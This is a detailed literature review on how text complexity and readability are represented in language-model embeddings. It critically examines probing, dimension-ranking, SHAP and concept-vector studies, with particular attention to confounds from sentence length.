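Complexity could still belong to the text alone if some readers found every text harder than other readers did, because everyone would rank texts in the same order. The assumption that complexity belongs to the text alone fails if a change to a text helps some readers much more than others, and fails completely if two readers rank the same texts differently.

There is good evidence that simplifying a text helps some readers more than others. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which simplifying health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English. In the eye-tracking data, simplification cut reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. However, much the same measures best predicted effort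 in both groups, so part of what makes a text hard seems to be common to different readers.

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, asked whether the reader also affects which layer of a language model best predicts reading times. They used recordings of non-native speakers reading 12 short encyclopedia texts in English, and compared the top and bottom quarters on a vocabulary test. These groups correspond roughly to advanced and intermediate learners. For 12 models, they applied the output matrix to the hidden states at every layer, which gives a surprisal for each word at each layer. They then measured how much the surprisal from layer *k* improved a prediction of reading times that already used word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two previous words. With Δ<sub>k</sub> as that improvement and *N* as the number of layers,

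predictive depth = (1 × Δ<sub>1</sub> + 2 × Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + *N* × Δ<sub>N</sub>) / (*N* × (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>N</sub>))

Predictive depth is the centre of gravity from the BERT studies, divided by the number of layers. For the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, predictive depth was greater for the low-vocabulary group in 10 of the 12 models. For total time on the word, including later returns, it was greater for that group in only 4. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that readers with a smaller vocabulary may rely on context earlier, since deeper layers tend to encode more context.

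The effect is small. The average difference for first-pass reading was 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model, and it would be about 0.011 without two of the Gemma models. The 12 models are also not 12 independent tests, because they all predict the same people's reading of the same texts. Hayakawa and Saggion add that greater predictive depth does not mean that reading was harder. Their study is modest evidence that the layer that predicts reading effort depends on whose effort is measured. The health experiment is a stronger reason to doubt that difficulty depends only on the text.

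### What could have a place in an embedding

A model computes an embedding from the text, so the embedding is the same whoever reads the text. It can encode features that contribute to complexity, such as sentence length, rare words, technical vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. Researchers can search for each feature separately, using labels that don't depend on a reader.

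A particular group's average judgement or reading time is also a reasonable target, because it gives each text a single value. But different groups may need different directions. Suppose an embedding encodes difficult sentence structure and technical vocabulary along two perpendicular directions. The direction for chemists who are learning English might weight these 0.8 and 0.2, while the direction for native speakers who know no chemistry might weight them 0.2 and 0.8.

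| Text | Structure | Vocabulary | Difficulty for chemists | Difficulty for native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab notes in short sentences | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| A long, winding sentence about breakfast | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Both groups' judgements can be decoded perfectly from this embedding, even though the groups rank the texts in opposite orders and the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.47. A probe trained on the chemists' judgements would find a real direction, but it would be wrong to call that direction the complexity of the text. No single score computed from the text could be right for both groups. To predict how hard a text is for a particular person, a model also needs information about that person, such as their vocabulary score or their knowledge of the subject.

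## Finding complexity in the parts of an embedding

One way to search an embedding for complexity is to rank its units by how much each changes between an easy text and a hard one. Researchers have also trained probes to predict ingredients of complexity, such as sentence length, and readers' ratings. Others have built a direction from a few pairs of easy and hard phrases, or measured the shape that a text's token vectors form together. With most of these methods, it is easy to mistake sentence length for complexity.

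### Ranking units with minimal pairs

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, ranked the 768 units of BERT's sentence embeddings for nine properties, though complexity was not one of them. A language model wrote 1,000 pairs of sentences for each property, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" for tense. A control set paired unrelated sentences. Karwa and Singh averaged the hidden states of the last layer to get one embedding per sentence. They then gave each unit an Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score, which combines three measurements:

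1. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how consistently a unit's value differs between the first and second sentences. Suppose the differences in five pairs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. Ranked by size, they get the ranks 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the ranks of the positive differences add up to 14 out of 15. Without a consistent difference, the sum would be about 7.5. The test converts the sum into a p-value, *p*.
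2. Mutual information, *M*, measures how much the unit's value reveals about whether a sentence came first or second in its pair.
3. Recursive feature elimination trains a linear classifier to tell first sentences from second ones, drops the least useful units and repeats until 20 remain. *R* is the size of a unit's weight in the final classifier, or 0 if the unit was dropped.

EDI = 0.6 × (−log *p*) + 0.2 × *M* + 0.2 × *R*

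Karwa and Singh rescale each measurement to run from 0 to 1. A unit with values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 on the three measurements would score (0.6 × 1.0) + (0.2 × 0.5) + 0 = 0.7. They gave the Wilcoxon test the largest weight because it best predicted a unit's importance in their trials.

The scores seem to have been rescaled separately for each property, so a high score means that a unit stands out from the others for that property, not that the property is strongly encoded. For example, the top unit for synonyms scored 0.88 and the top unit for intensifiers such as *surprisingly* scored 0.89, although the full embedding was far less informative about synonym pairs than about intensifiers.

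To test the ranking, they added units from the top until a linear classifier reached 95% of the accuracy it had with all 768. They also tried the 100 lowest-ranked units, and the top 25 units for each of the other sets of pairs. The last column gives the highest accuracy among those other sets. All figures except the unit counts are percentages of correct answers, and guessing scores 50%.

| Property | All units | Units needed for 95% of that | 100 lowest units | Another set's top 25 |
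|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (*is* or *could be*) | 99.8 | 4 | 59.8 | 96.5 |
| Polarity (*passed* or *failed*) | 97.8 | 8 | 55.8 | 89.5 |
| Quantity (*two* or *several*) | 100.0 | 9 | 64.3 | 90.3 |
| Negation | 99.3 | 11 | 58.0 | 91.0 |
| Tense | 99.8 | 11 | 46.3 | 91.5 |
| Intensifier | 99.3 | 19 | 51.5 | 85.5 |
| Definiteness (*the* or *a*) | 94.5 | 25 | 54.3 | 84.3 |
| Active or passive voice | 100.0 | 30 | 52.0 | 84.0 |
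| Synonym | 74.0 | 392 | 46.3 | 61.8 |
| Unrelated sentences | 52.0 | 1 | 45.8 | 53.3 |

For five of the nine properties, 11 units or fewer were enough. That doesn't show that the other units lack the information, because if 100 units all carried the same signal, any ten of them might be enough.

Testing the 100 lowest-ranked units is only a partial check. A linear classifier got little information from them, but for tense, 657 units are neither in this group nor among the 11 top units. The last column suggests that many of these also carry information about tense. The 25 top units for unrelated sentences predicted tense with 91.5% accuracy, although they should have no special connection with it and none of their ten best is among the ten best for tense. To show that tense is confined to 11 units, Karwa and Singh would have had to train a classifier on the other 757. They also did no ablation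 to test whether BERT uses the top units.

Synonym pairs looked much like unrelated sentences, with no unit that differed significantly in the Wilcoxon test. But this is weak evidence of how BERT encodes synonymy, because the labels "first" and "second" are arbitrary, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. "The music was calming" could come before or after "The music was soothing". The accuracy of 74% suggests that the model that wrote the pairs tended to order them in some way, such as putting the more common word first. A search for difficult vocabulary would also need near-synonyms, such as *help* and *assist*, but with the easier word always first.

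Many of the other pairs differ in an obvious word. A unit that responded only to the word *not* would rank high for negation, because averaging mixes that word's vector into the embedding. The passive sentences also tend to be longer than the active ones, so the top units for voice may partly track length.

The number of units needed also varies between models. Voice took one unit in GPT-2 but 263 in MPNet, another encoder. Intensifiers took 4 units in GPT-2 and 347 in MPNet.

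### Finding units that work together

The Wilcoxon test and mutual information treat each unit separately, whereas intrinsic probing looks for the set of units that is most informative as a group. There are too many possible sets to train a probe for each. Even a search that adds one unit at a time would have to train 768 probes to choose the first unit, 767 to choose the second, and about 37,000 in total to choose 50.

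Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the word vectors. It consists of the average of every unit and a table of how each pair of units varies together. To get a probe for a smaller set of units, they simply deleted the entries for the rest. The probability that a word with vector *h* is in the past tense is then

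*p*(past | *h*) = *p*(*h* | past) *p*(past) / (*p*(*h* | past) *p*(past) + *p*(*h* | present) *p*(present))

This probe can use information that no linear classifier can. In the earlier example, two units have the same sign only in questions. Once both units are in the set, the probe can detect that they vary together in questions and in opposite directions elsewhere.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) tested properties such as tense, case and gender in 36 languages. About 35 of the 768 units in multilingual BERT's last layer captured most of the information the probe could find, compared with about 10 units in fastText, an older model with one fixed vector per word. These estimates of information are probably too low, because the probe assumes that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and they don't follow one exactly. The estimates sometimes fell when a unit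 was added, which can't happen to the true amount of information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead trains a single probe to work with any set of units.

Researchers could apply intrinsic probing to complexity by fitting one Gaussian to the embeddings of the texts at each CEFR level, but this method would have the same limitation as the EDI score.

### Predicting the ingredients of complexity

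Another approach is to search for the features that make a text hard, one at a time. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) did this in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*. They measured 68 linguistic features in 23,943 English sentences and trained linear probes to predict each feature from every layer of the 12-layer BERT. Many of these features depend on sentence length, so the team also calculated how well length alone predicted each one. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over layers.

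| Group of features | BERT | Sentence length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and word length | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Variety of words | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Verb inflection | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Verbs and the words attached to them | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Shape of the parse tree | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Order of subject, verb and object | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Types of grammatical relation | 0.69 | 0.34 |
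| Subordinate clauses | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The probes scored 0.78 on both the variety of words and the shape of the parse tree, but the result for tree shape is less informative, because a probe given only sentence length would get most of that score. The same probe would score far lower on variety of words. A length baseline matters most for tree shape because tree depth and the distance between linked words are among the features most often associated with difficult syntax.

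Information about length and parts of speech began to fade in the first few layers, while subordinate clauses and word order became easier to decode in the middle layers. If a measure of complexity combined all of these features, the layer where it was easiest to decode would depend on how much weight each feature got.

Sarti, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2021), in *That Looks Hard*, connected such features to human judgements. They used 1,115 newspaper sentences that 20 people had each rated for complexity from 1 to 7. According to *Linguistic Knowledge Can Enhance Encoder-Decoder Models (If You Let It)* (2024), which uses the same collection, the sentences come in fixed lengths of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 tokens, so researchers can compare sentences of roughly equal length.

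Sentence length alone accounted for 62% of the variation in the ratings. A model using about 100 linguistic features accounted for 74%. Sarti and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the ratings, and it accounted for 75%. Length therefore explains most of what either model could predict.

Sarti and colleagues found that subordinate clauses were associated with higher complexity ratings across all sentences, but with slightly lower ratings among sentences of similar length. People seem to find sentences with subordinate clauses complex largely because those sentences are long. Numerals and longer words were still associated with higher ratings among sentences of similar length.

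Probes decoded complexity-related features from ALBERT more accurately after it was trained to predict either the ratings or eye movements for a separate set of sentences. In Miaschi and colleagues' study, by contrast, training BERT to identify a writer's native language made many features harder to decode. Because training may have strengthened or moved the information, a model trained to predict complexity is a poor guide to where the original model encoded it.

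### Predicting complexity directly

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, trained probes on the ratings themselves. They labelled English sentences from the same collection "simple" if they were rated below average and "complex" otherwise, then probed each layer of multilingual BERT.

The baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a sentence by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It does not capture word order or context. The complexity probe beat this baseline at nearly every layer. A similar probe for ambiguous sentences did better than guessing but no better than TF-IDF, so it could have relied on individual words. For example, *man* and *woman* were among the words that marked a sentence as unambiguous.

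The complexity result is much weaker than it looks. The complex sentences averaged 24.8 words and the simple ones 14.0, so, as Bhattacharya and colleagues point out, the probe might have detected only length. The TF-IDF baseline doesn't rule this out, because TF-IDF usually rescales every sentence to the same total weight, which hides much of the difference in length. A length cut-off, such as calling every sentence over 19 words complex, would have been a better baseline. The collection was designed to allow comparisons at equal length, but splitting it at the average rating lost that advantage.

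We would also expect a flat layer profile if the probe were detecting something simple. Accuracy stayed high at almost every layer of multilingual BERT. *AdaptiveK* (2025) found a slight rise in Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between a linear probe's predictions and the complexity labels rose from 0.766 at layer 4 to 0.814 at layer 22, then fell to 0.801 at layer 24. Most of what the probe could predict at layer 22 was already available at layer 4, although the paper concludes that deeper layers capture complexity progressively better. The profile alone can't show how much of the later gain reflects anything other than length or vocabulary.

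*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) adds selectivity scores to the TF-IDF comparison for questions in several languages. These scores help rule out memorization of the training data, but a probe that generalizes well could still be measuring length.

### A complexity vector from seven pairs

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, needed no ratings and no trained probe. They chose seven pairs of phrases with similar meanings, such as *help* and *assist*, or *very common* and *prevalent*. They subtracted the vector of the simpler phrase from that of the harder one and averaged the seven differences:

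*d* = ((*assist* − *help*) + (*prevalent* − *very common*) + …) / 7

Subtraction should cancel the meaning that the two phrases share and leave the difference in style. They scored a new text by averaging the cosine similarities between *d* and each word's vector. They then tested whether the harder text in a pair got the higher score, choosing the best model and layer on separate data. The sentence pairs came from Simple Wikipedia and ordinary Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

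| Method | Words and phrases | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| How common the words are | 83.2 | 51.0 |
| Complexity vector in GloVe (one fixed vector per word) | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Complexity vector in the best transformer | 86.2 | 76.5 |

For words and phrases, the vector improves accuracy by only three points over a count of how common the words are. Lyu and colleagues rescaled every unit because a few units with very large values can dominate a cosine similarity. This raised the vector's accuracy to 90.4% for words and phrases but lowered it to 73.9% for sentences.

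For sentences, the advantage over word frequency is 25 points, which is better evidence that the vector captures something besides frequency. It isn't clear what, but it could be sentence length, since sentences in Simple Wikipedia are probably shorter and a transformer's hidden states contain information about length. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare their method with a length baseline.

The seven simpler phrases have 12 words in total and the seven harder ones have 11, so the vector is unlikely to represent the number of words. But the harder phrase in each pair has longer words on average, and most of the harder phrases sound more formal. The vector could therefore represent word length or formality as much as difficulty. Lyu and colleagues describe it as a measure of vocabulary and don't claim that it captures sentence structure.

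### The intrinsic dimension of a text

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each text separately, using the vectors of all its tokens as the points. Cheng and colleagues had measured the intrinsic dimension of a cloud in which each point came from a different passage.

Pedashenko and colleagues' main estimate of dimension uses the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. For a large number of points *n*, the network's length grows in proportion to *n*<sup>(*d* − 1)/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the dimension. Doubling the points multiplies the length by about 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.83 in eight and 1.87 in ten, so the differences are small at high dimensions. They left out texts under 150 tokens, for which the estimates were unstable.

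With Gemma 2 2B, scientific and technical texts had average dimensions of about 7.5 to 8, compared with 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles and 9 to 10.5 for opinion, forum posts and fiction. The order was nearly the same with Qwen 2.5 and RoBERTa. The paper describes scientific prose as the "simplest" kind for current models.

Intrinsic dimension mainly tracks repetition. Scientific papers reuse the same terms, and repeated words have similar vectors, so these papers score lower than stories, which vary their vocabulary. The measure therefore differs from complexity in a reader's sense, since most people would find a medical paper harder than a short story. Intrinsic dimension rose with the variety of words (correlations of about 0.45 to 0.49) and fell when neighbouring sentences shared words (about −0.4). It had little relation to measures of syntax.

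However, the dimension rises with difficulty when the topic stays the same. Pedashenko and colleagues measured three versions of each of 189 texts, and the average dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones. They describe the texts in one place as written by students at different levels and elsewhere as written for readers at different levels. The second description fits the collection, which other researchers built for readability research. Pedashenko and colleagues attribute the rise to more varied and less repetitive wording in the advanced versions.

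In another experiment, a language model rewrote 40 texts in styles associated with high or low intrinsic dimension. All four personal or informal styles raised it. Of the seven formal styles, one lowered it, two raised it and four made no significant difference. The evidence that a scientific style lowers intrinsic dimension is therefore mostly correlational, although the paper's abstract presents the effect as causal.

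Once text length was taken into account, intrinsic dimension was almost unrelated to how well the model predicted the text, so it differs from average surprisal, which was one of the better predictors of reading effort. Pedashenko and colleagues warn against using it as a general proxy for difficulty. It also can't show where an embedding encodes complexity, because it describes the spread of many token vectors, and averaging them into one vector discards that spread.

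### Separating vocabulary, syntax and length

These methods differ in how well they separate the main ingredients of complexity:

| Method | Vocabulary | Syntax | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI score | Not tested, since the synonym pairs have no order | Separate pairs for voice and tense | Mixed in when one sentence is longer |
| Probes for 68 features | Separate labels for variety of words | Separate labels, but tree shape closely follows length | Separate label and baseline |
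| Ratings compared at equal length | Partly separated | Partly separated | Held nearly constant |
| Simple-or-complex probe | Mixed in | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| Vector from seven pairs | Main target, mixed with word length and formality | Not targeted | Balanced in the seven pairs, not in the test sentences |
| Intrinsic dimension | Variety and repetition | Little effect | Fairly stable above 150 tokens |

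A cleaner search could combine several methods, using three sets of sentence pairs. The first set would differ only in vocabulary, as in "They help the patients" and "They assist the patients". The second would differ in structure but not in word or syllable counts, like the earlier sentences about the horse and the dog. The third would only add easy words, as in "The dog ran" and "The dog ran and ran and ran". Researchers could find the direction for each set and remove all three from the embeddings. If a new probe could then no longer predict readers' ratings, complexity would be a mixture of these three features and not encoded separately. If the probe still worked, researchers could look for what other information it used, such as the topic or the knowledge that a text assumes.

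## Whether readability classifiers use recognisable linguistic features

A classifier that sorts texts by reading level might rely on features linguists associate with difficulty, such as rare words and subordinate clauses, or it might mostly measure length. Its accuracy doesn't show which it does. Wong and Tanner (2026), in *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, compared classifiers built on handcrafted linguistic features with fine-tuned language models in five languages. They tested whether the language models use the same features as the simpler classifiers, not just whether those features can be decoded from them.

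### The two kinds of classifier

The sentences come from *ReadMe++* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 112 sources in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, including novels, contracts and user reviews. Three people rated each sentence on the CEFR scale for language learners, which runs from A1 to C2. They ranked the sentences in groups of five before rating each one, which makes it harder to give everything the same middling level. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.67 in Arabic and Hindi to 0.78 in English. The labels therefore reflect the raters' judgments of difficulty and are fairly noisy.

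Wong and Tanner used 9,685 of these sentences and kept 30% for testing. For the simpler classifiers, they measured 211 linguistic features in English and 141 in the other languages, leaving out readability formulas. To remove near-duplicates, they grouped highly correlated features and kept one from each group, which left 59 in English and 32 to 35 in the other languages. They trained three standard classifiers on these features: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

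For each language, Wong and Tanner fine-tuned two 12-layer encoders, the multilingual XLM-R and a model made for that language, such as BERT for English or AraBERT for Arabic. Each language model predicted the level from the hidden state of the marker at the start of the input. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large errors more than small ones.

| | English | Arabic | French | Hindi | Russian |
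|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best handcrafted classifier | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| XLM-R | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Encoder for that language | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Lead of the better encoder | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The encoders outperformed the handcrafted classifiers in every language, and their lead was by far the largest in Arabic. Still, the more accurate encoder in each language got the exact level right for only 53% to 64% of sentences, compared with 44% to 51% for the best handcrafted classifier. On a score that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, the French and Hindi encoders did worse than the handcrafted classifiers, but XLM-R did better. Wong and Tanner did not average over several training runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between encoders mean little.

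### Dividing a prediction among features

Wong and Tanner ranked the handcrafted features using SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides a prediction among its input features. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction from adding that feature, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier's score for C2 is 2.0 given no information about a sentence, 3.5 given only the sentence's length, 3.0 given only its average word length, and 4.0 given both. Sentence length raises the score by 1.5 if it is added first and by 1.0 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.25. Word length raises it by 1.0 or 0.5, so its SHAP value is 0.75. The two values add up to the whole rise from 2.0 to 4.0.

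A feature's overall importance is the average size of its SHAP values:

importance of feature *i* = (1 / *nK*) Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> |*S*<sub>jik</sub>|

*S*<sub>jik</sub> is the SHAP value of feature *i* for sentence *j* and level *k*, *n* is the number of test sentences, and *K* is 6, the number of levels. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Because the three classifiers produce values on different scales, Wong and Tanner ranked the features within each classifier and averaged the ranks. These were the top five in each language:

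| Rank | English | Arabic | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words of over two syllables | Characters | Characters per sentence | Characters per word | Characters |
| 2 | Characters | Characters per word | Characters | Characters | Characters per word |
| 3 | Characters per word | Stop words (such as *the*) | Type-token ratio | Nouns | Adjectives |
| 4 | Nouns | Adjectives | Characters per word | Adpositions (such as *in*) | Nouns per word |
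| 5 | Age at which people learn the words | Different coordinating conjunctions | Adpositions | Coordinating conjunctions | Variety of words, adjusted for length |

The top two features in every language measure the length of the sentence or of its words. Wong and Tanner write that such features fill the top three places in every language, but their ranking shows this only for English and Arabic. An earlier study of Filipino children's texts, Imperial and Ong's *Under the Microscope* (2021), found something similar using a different measure of importance. Word count and average sentence length ranked first and second in a random forest, though with wide margins of error.

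More characters, longer words, and more adjectives and adpositions pushed predictions towards harder levels. A higher type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) pushed them towards easier levels. The ratio falls as a sentence gets longer and words such as *the* recur, so shorter sentences tend to have higher ratios. A version adjusted for length pushed predictions towards harder levels in Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

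SHAP rankings can be misleading when features are correlated. For two of the three classifiers, Wong and Tanner estimated the features treated as unknown from the known ones, so a feature can get credit for helping to predict another, even if the classifier gives it no weight. Grouping the features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because features with correlations of up to 0.7 can end up in different groups.

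### How concept activation vectors work

An encoder doesn't receive a noun count as input, so a SHAP value for "number of nouns" isn't available. Wong and Tanner instead used a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed for image classifiers, for example to test whether stripes influence the label "zebra". For readability it works as follows:

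1. Choose a concept set, such as the 100 sentences with the most nouns.
2. Draw a random set of 100 sentences from the same pool.
3. At one layer, train a linear classifier to tell the hidden states of the two sets apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector *v*. Its accuracy shows how separable the concept is.
4. Take the test sentences that belong to a given level, such as C2. For each one, compute how fast the predicted probability of C2 changes as the hidden state moves along *v*. This rate is the directional derivative, the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the probability.
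5. Count the share of sentences with a positive derivative. A share near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.
6. Repeat with 500 or 1,000 random sets and test whether the average share differs from 0.5.

Suppose a hidden state has two units, the concept vector for "many nouns" is (0.6, 0.8), and the test data contain four C2 sentences:

| Sentence | Gradient of the C2 probability | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) |
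|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.14 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.18 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. Moving the first sentence 0.1 along the vector would raise its C2 probability by about 0.04. The second sentence counts as much towards the score, although its derivative is about a tenth as large.

The significance test in step 6 is fairly easy to pass because every run uses the same concept set. If a researcher picked 100 sentences at random and called them a concept, those sentences would still differ slightly from the average sentence, and over 1,000 runs a small but steady departure from 0.5 could become significant. A stricter test would compare each real concept with many random sets of sentences.

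### Which concepts move the encoders' predictions

In all five languages, the concept sets for the ten highest-ranked features were easier to separate from random sentences than those for the ten lowest-ranked. The directional results varied more. Wong and Tanner, who number the layers from 0 to 11, looked for runs of neighbouring layers where most of the top ten features pushed predictions in the same direction as in the handcrafted classifiers.

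| Language | Encoder with the clearer pattern | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | 0–5 |
| French | CamemBERT | 6–11 |
| Russian | RuBERT | 4–6 |
| Hindi | XLM-R | 3–5 |
| Arabic | Neither | None |

The result was clearest in English BERT, where moving a hidden state towards longer and denser sentences tended to raise the probability of C2 and lower that of A1 across the first six layers. This held for characters, characters per word, nouns, and words that people learn late. The type-token ratio and pronouns per word had the opposite effect, as they did in the handcrafted classifiers.

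XLM-R was less consistent in English, French and Russian, and many of its English scores varied widely from one layer to the next. Some of this inconsistency may come from the method. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied concept vectors in image models and found that vectors for the same concept at different layers can have different effects on the output.

The three-layer runs in Russian and Hindi are weaker evidence than the six-layer runs, because Wong and Tanner chose the layers after seeing the scores. They suggest that the Hindi encoder did badly because the Hindi dataset is small and evenly spread across levels, and that the encoder's more limited pretraining may also have contributed. The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R learned from the same Hindi sentences.

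### Shared features or shared length

Wong and Tanner conclude that the encoders' gains "rest on linguistic features the field already trusts", but their results support a narrower claim. The handcrafted classifiers already had those features and still scored 0.05 to 0.20 lower, so the features alone can't explain the encoders' lead. The encoders must combine the features better or use other information as well.

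Agreement between the two kinds of classifier on whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted level is also weak evidence, because both learned from the same labels. Harder sentences in this dataset tend to be longer, so any classifier that predicts the labels well will tend to give long sentences higher levels, whatever else it has learned.

Length also affects most of the concepts. Six of the top ten features in English are counts that grow with sentence length, as are eight in French and five in each of the other languages. The type-token ratio, which falls with length, is in the top ten in every language. Altogether, 34 of the 50 top-ten features depend on sentence length by definition. The 100 sentences with the most nouns will mostly be very long, as will the 100 with the most adpositions and the 100 with the most characters, so the concept vectors for these features may all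 point in much the same direction.

Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. A vector made for one concept is entangled with another if examples of the second concept also score higher along it. Suppose one unit tracks sentence length and another tracks the share of words that are nouns. The sentences with the most nouns will be much longer than average but only slightly richer in nouns, so the concept vector might point along (3, 1). Suppose also that the model raises the C2 probability for long sentences and lowers it for noun-rich ones, with a gradient of (0.2, −0.3). The derivative along this vector is proportional to 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Because it is positive, a researcher would wrongly conclude that nouns push this model towards C2.

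Two of the English concepts, average word length in characters and the average age at which people learn the words, are less exposed to this problem because they don't automatically rise when a sentence gets longer. Both pushed BERT's predictions in the expected direction, which is the study's best evidence that an encoder uses more than sentence length. It isn't conclusive, because long sentences may tend to contain longer and rarer words.

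### Separable concepts without influence in Arabic

In Arabic, linear classifiers distinguished sentences for the top ten concepts from random sentences with 90% to 98% accuracy in both encoders. But moving hidden states along the directions the classifiers learned did not consistently raise or lower the predicted readability level in any group of layers.

Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic morphology may weaken the link between surface counts and difficulty. Arabic forms many words by fitting a root of a few consonants into a pattern of vowels, so character counts may indicate less about how hard a word is. This fits the low score of the handcrafted Arabic classifiers. However, character counts ranked first in those classifiers and pushed predictions in the usual direction, so they have some relevance to the Arabic labels.

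The method used to compute the vector could also be responsible, since a linear classifier's weights may not point from one set to the other. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, and hidden states also vary along (1, 1) for unrelated reasons. The classifier separates the sets best with weights close to (1, −1), because these cancel the unrelated variation. If the gradient of the C2 probability is (0.2, 0.3), the derivative is positive along the concept's true direction (0.2) but negative along the classifier's weights (0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1).

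In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found this divergence in image models where they knew the true direction. The difference between the average vectors of the two sets of images matched the true direction better at every layer they compared, although the classifier's weights separated the images better. Repeating the Arabic test with differences between averages would show whether the gap comes from the method.

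The choice of sentences may also matter. Wong and Tanner enlarged the Arabic pool to about 15,000 sentences, mostly from school materials, so each concept set is the most extreme 0.7% of the pool, compared with roughly the top 10% in French, Hindi and Russian. They argue that a change of source affects the concept and random sets equally, but this is not true if the most extreme sentences come mainly from one source. The English pool was similarly large and mixed, and BERT still showed a clear pattern, so the choice of sentences is at most part of the explanation.

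Another possibility is that the Arabic encoders rely on information that the handcrafted features miss. That would explain why their lead over the handcrafted classifiers is at least twice as large as in any other language.

### Holding length fixed

Dividing every count by the number of words would reduce the confound with length, and *Uniform Complexity for Text Generation* (2022) used only normalised features for this reason. But the type-token ratio is already divided by the number of words and still falls as length increases. Comparing sentences of equal length is more reliable.

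The closest existing experiment is by Sarti and colleagues, who trained ALBERT on people's complexity ratings. They trained one version on sentences of all lengths and another only on sentences of 9 to 11 tokens. They then used linear probes to measure how well each version encoded the linguistic features of a separate set of ordinary sentences. The table gives the share of the variation in each feature that the probes could predict.

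| Feature | Before training on ratings | Trained on all lengths | Trained on 9–11 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Longest link between two words | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Characters per word | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Share of pronouns | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Share of numerals | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

When the training sentences varied in length, training mainly made sentence length and the related features of tree shape easier to decode. When the sentences were nearly the same length, those features became slightly harder to decode, while word length, pronouns and numerals became easier. This suggests that much of the apparent gain in syntax came from length, and that the model picks up other features when length can't predict the ratings. The model in the second case was trained on only 173 sentences, which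 might explain why the length-related features didn't improve, but not why the others did. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the features that can be decoded from it, and the ratings are not CEFR levels.

Pouw, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cognitive Processing Complexity*, trained XLM-R to predict eye movements, such as the total time readers spend looking at a sentence. On English text, it did about as well as a model given only sentence and word length. They then shuffled the words within each sentence, which changed word order but kept length fixed. Explained variance stayed about the same, but *R*² fell. These two measures of fit differ only in that *R*² also penalises predictions that are too high or too low on average, so shuffling mainly shifted the predictions as a whole. This shift supports the paper's conclusion that the model is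 sensitive to word order, but most of what the model predicted did not depend on word order.

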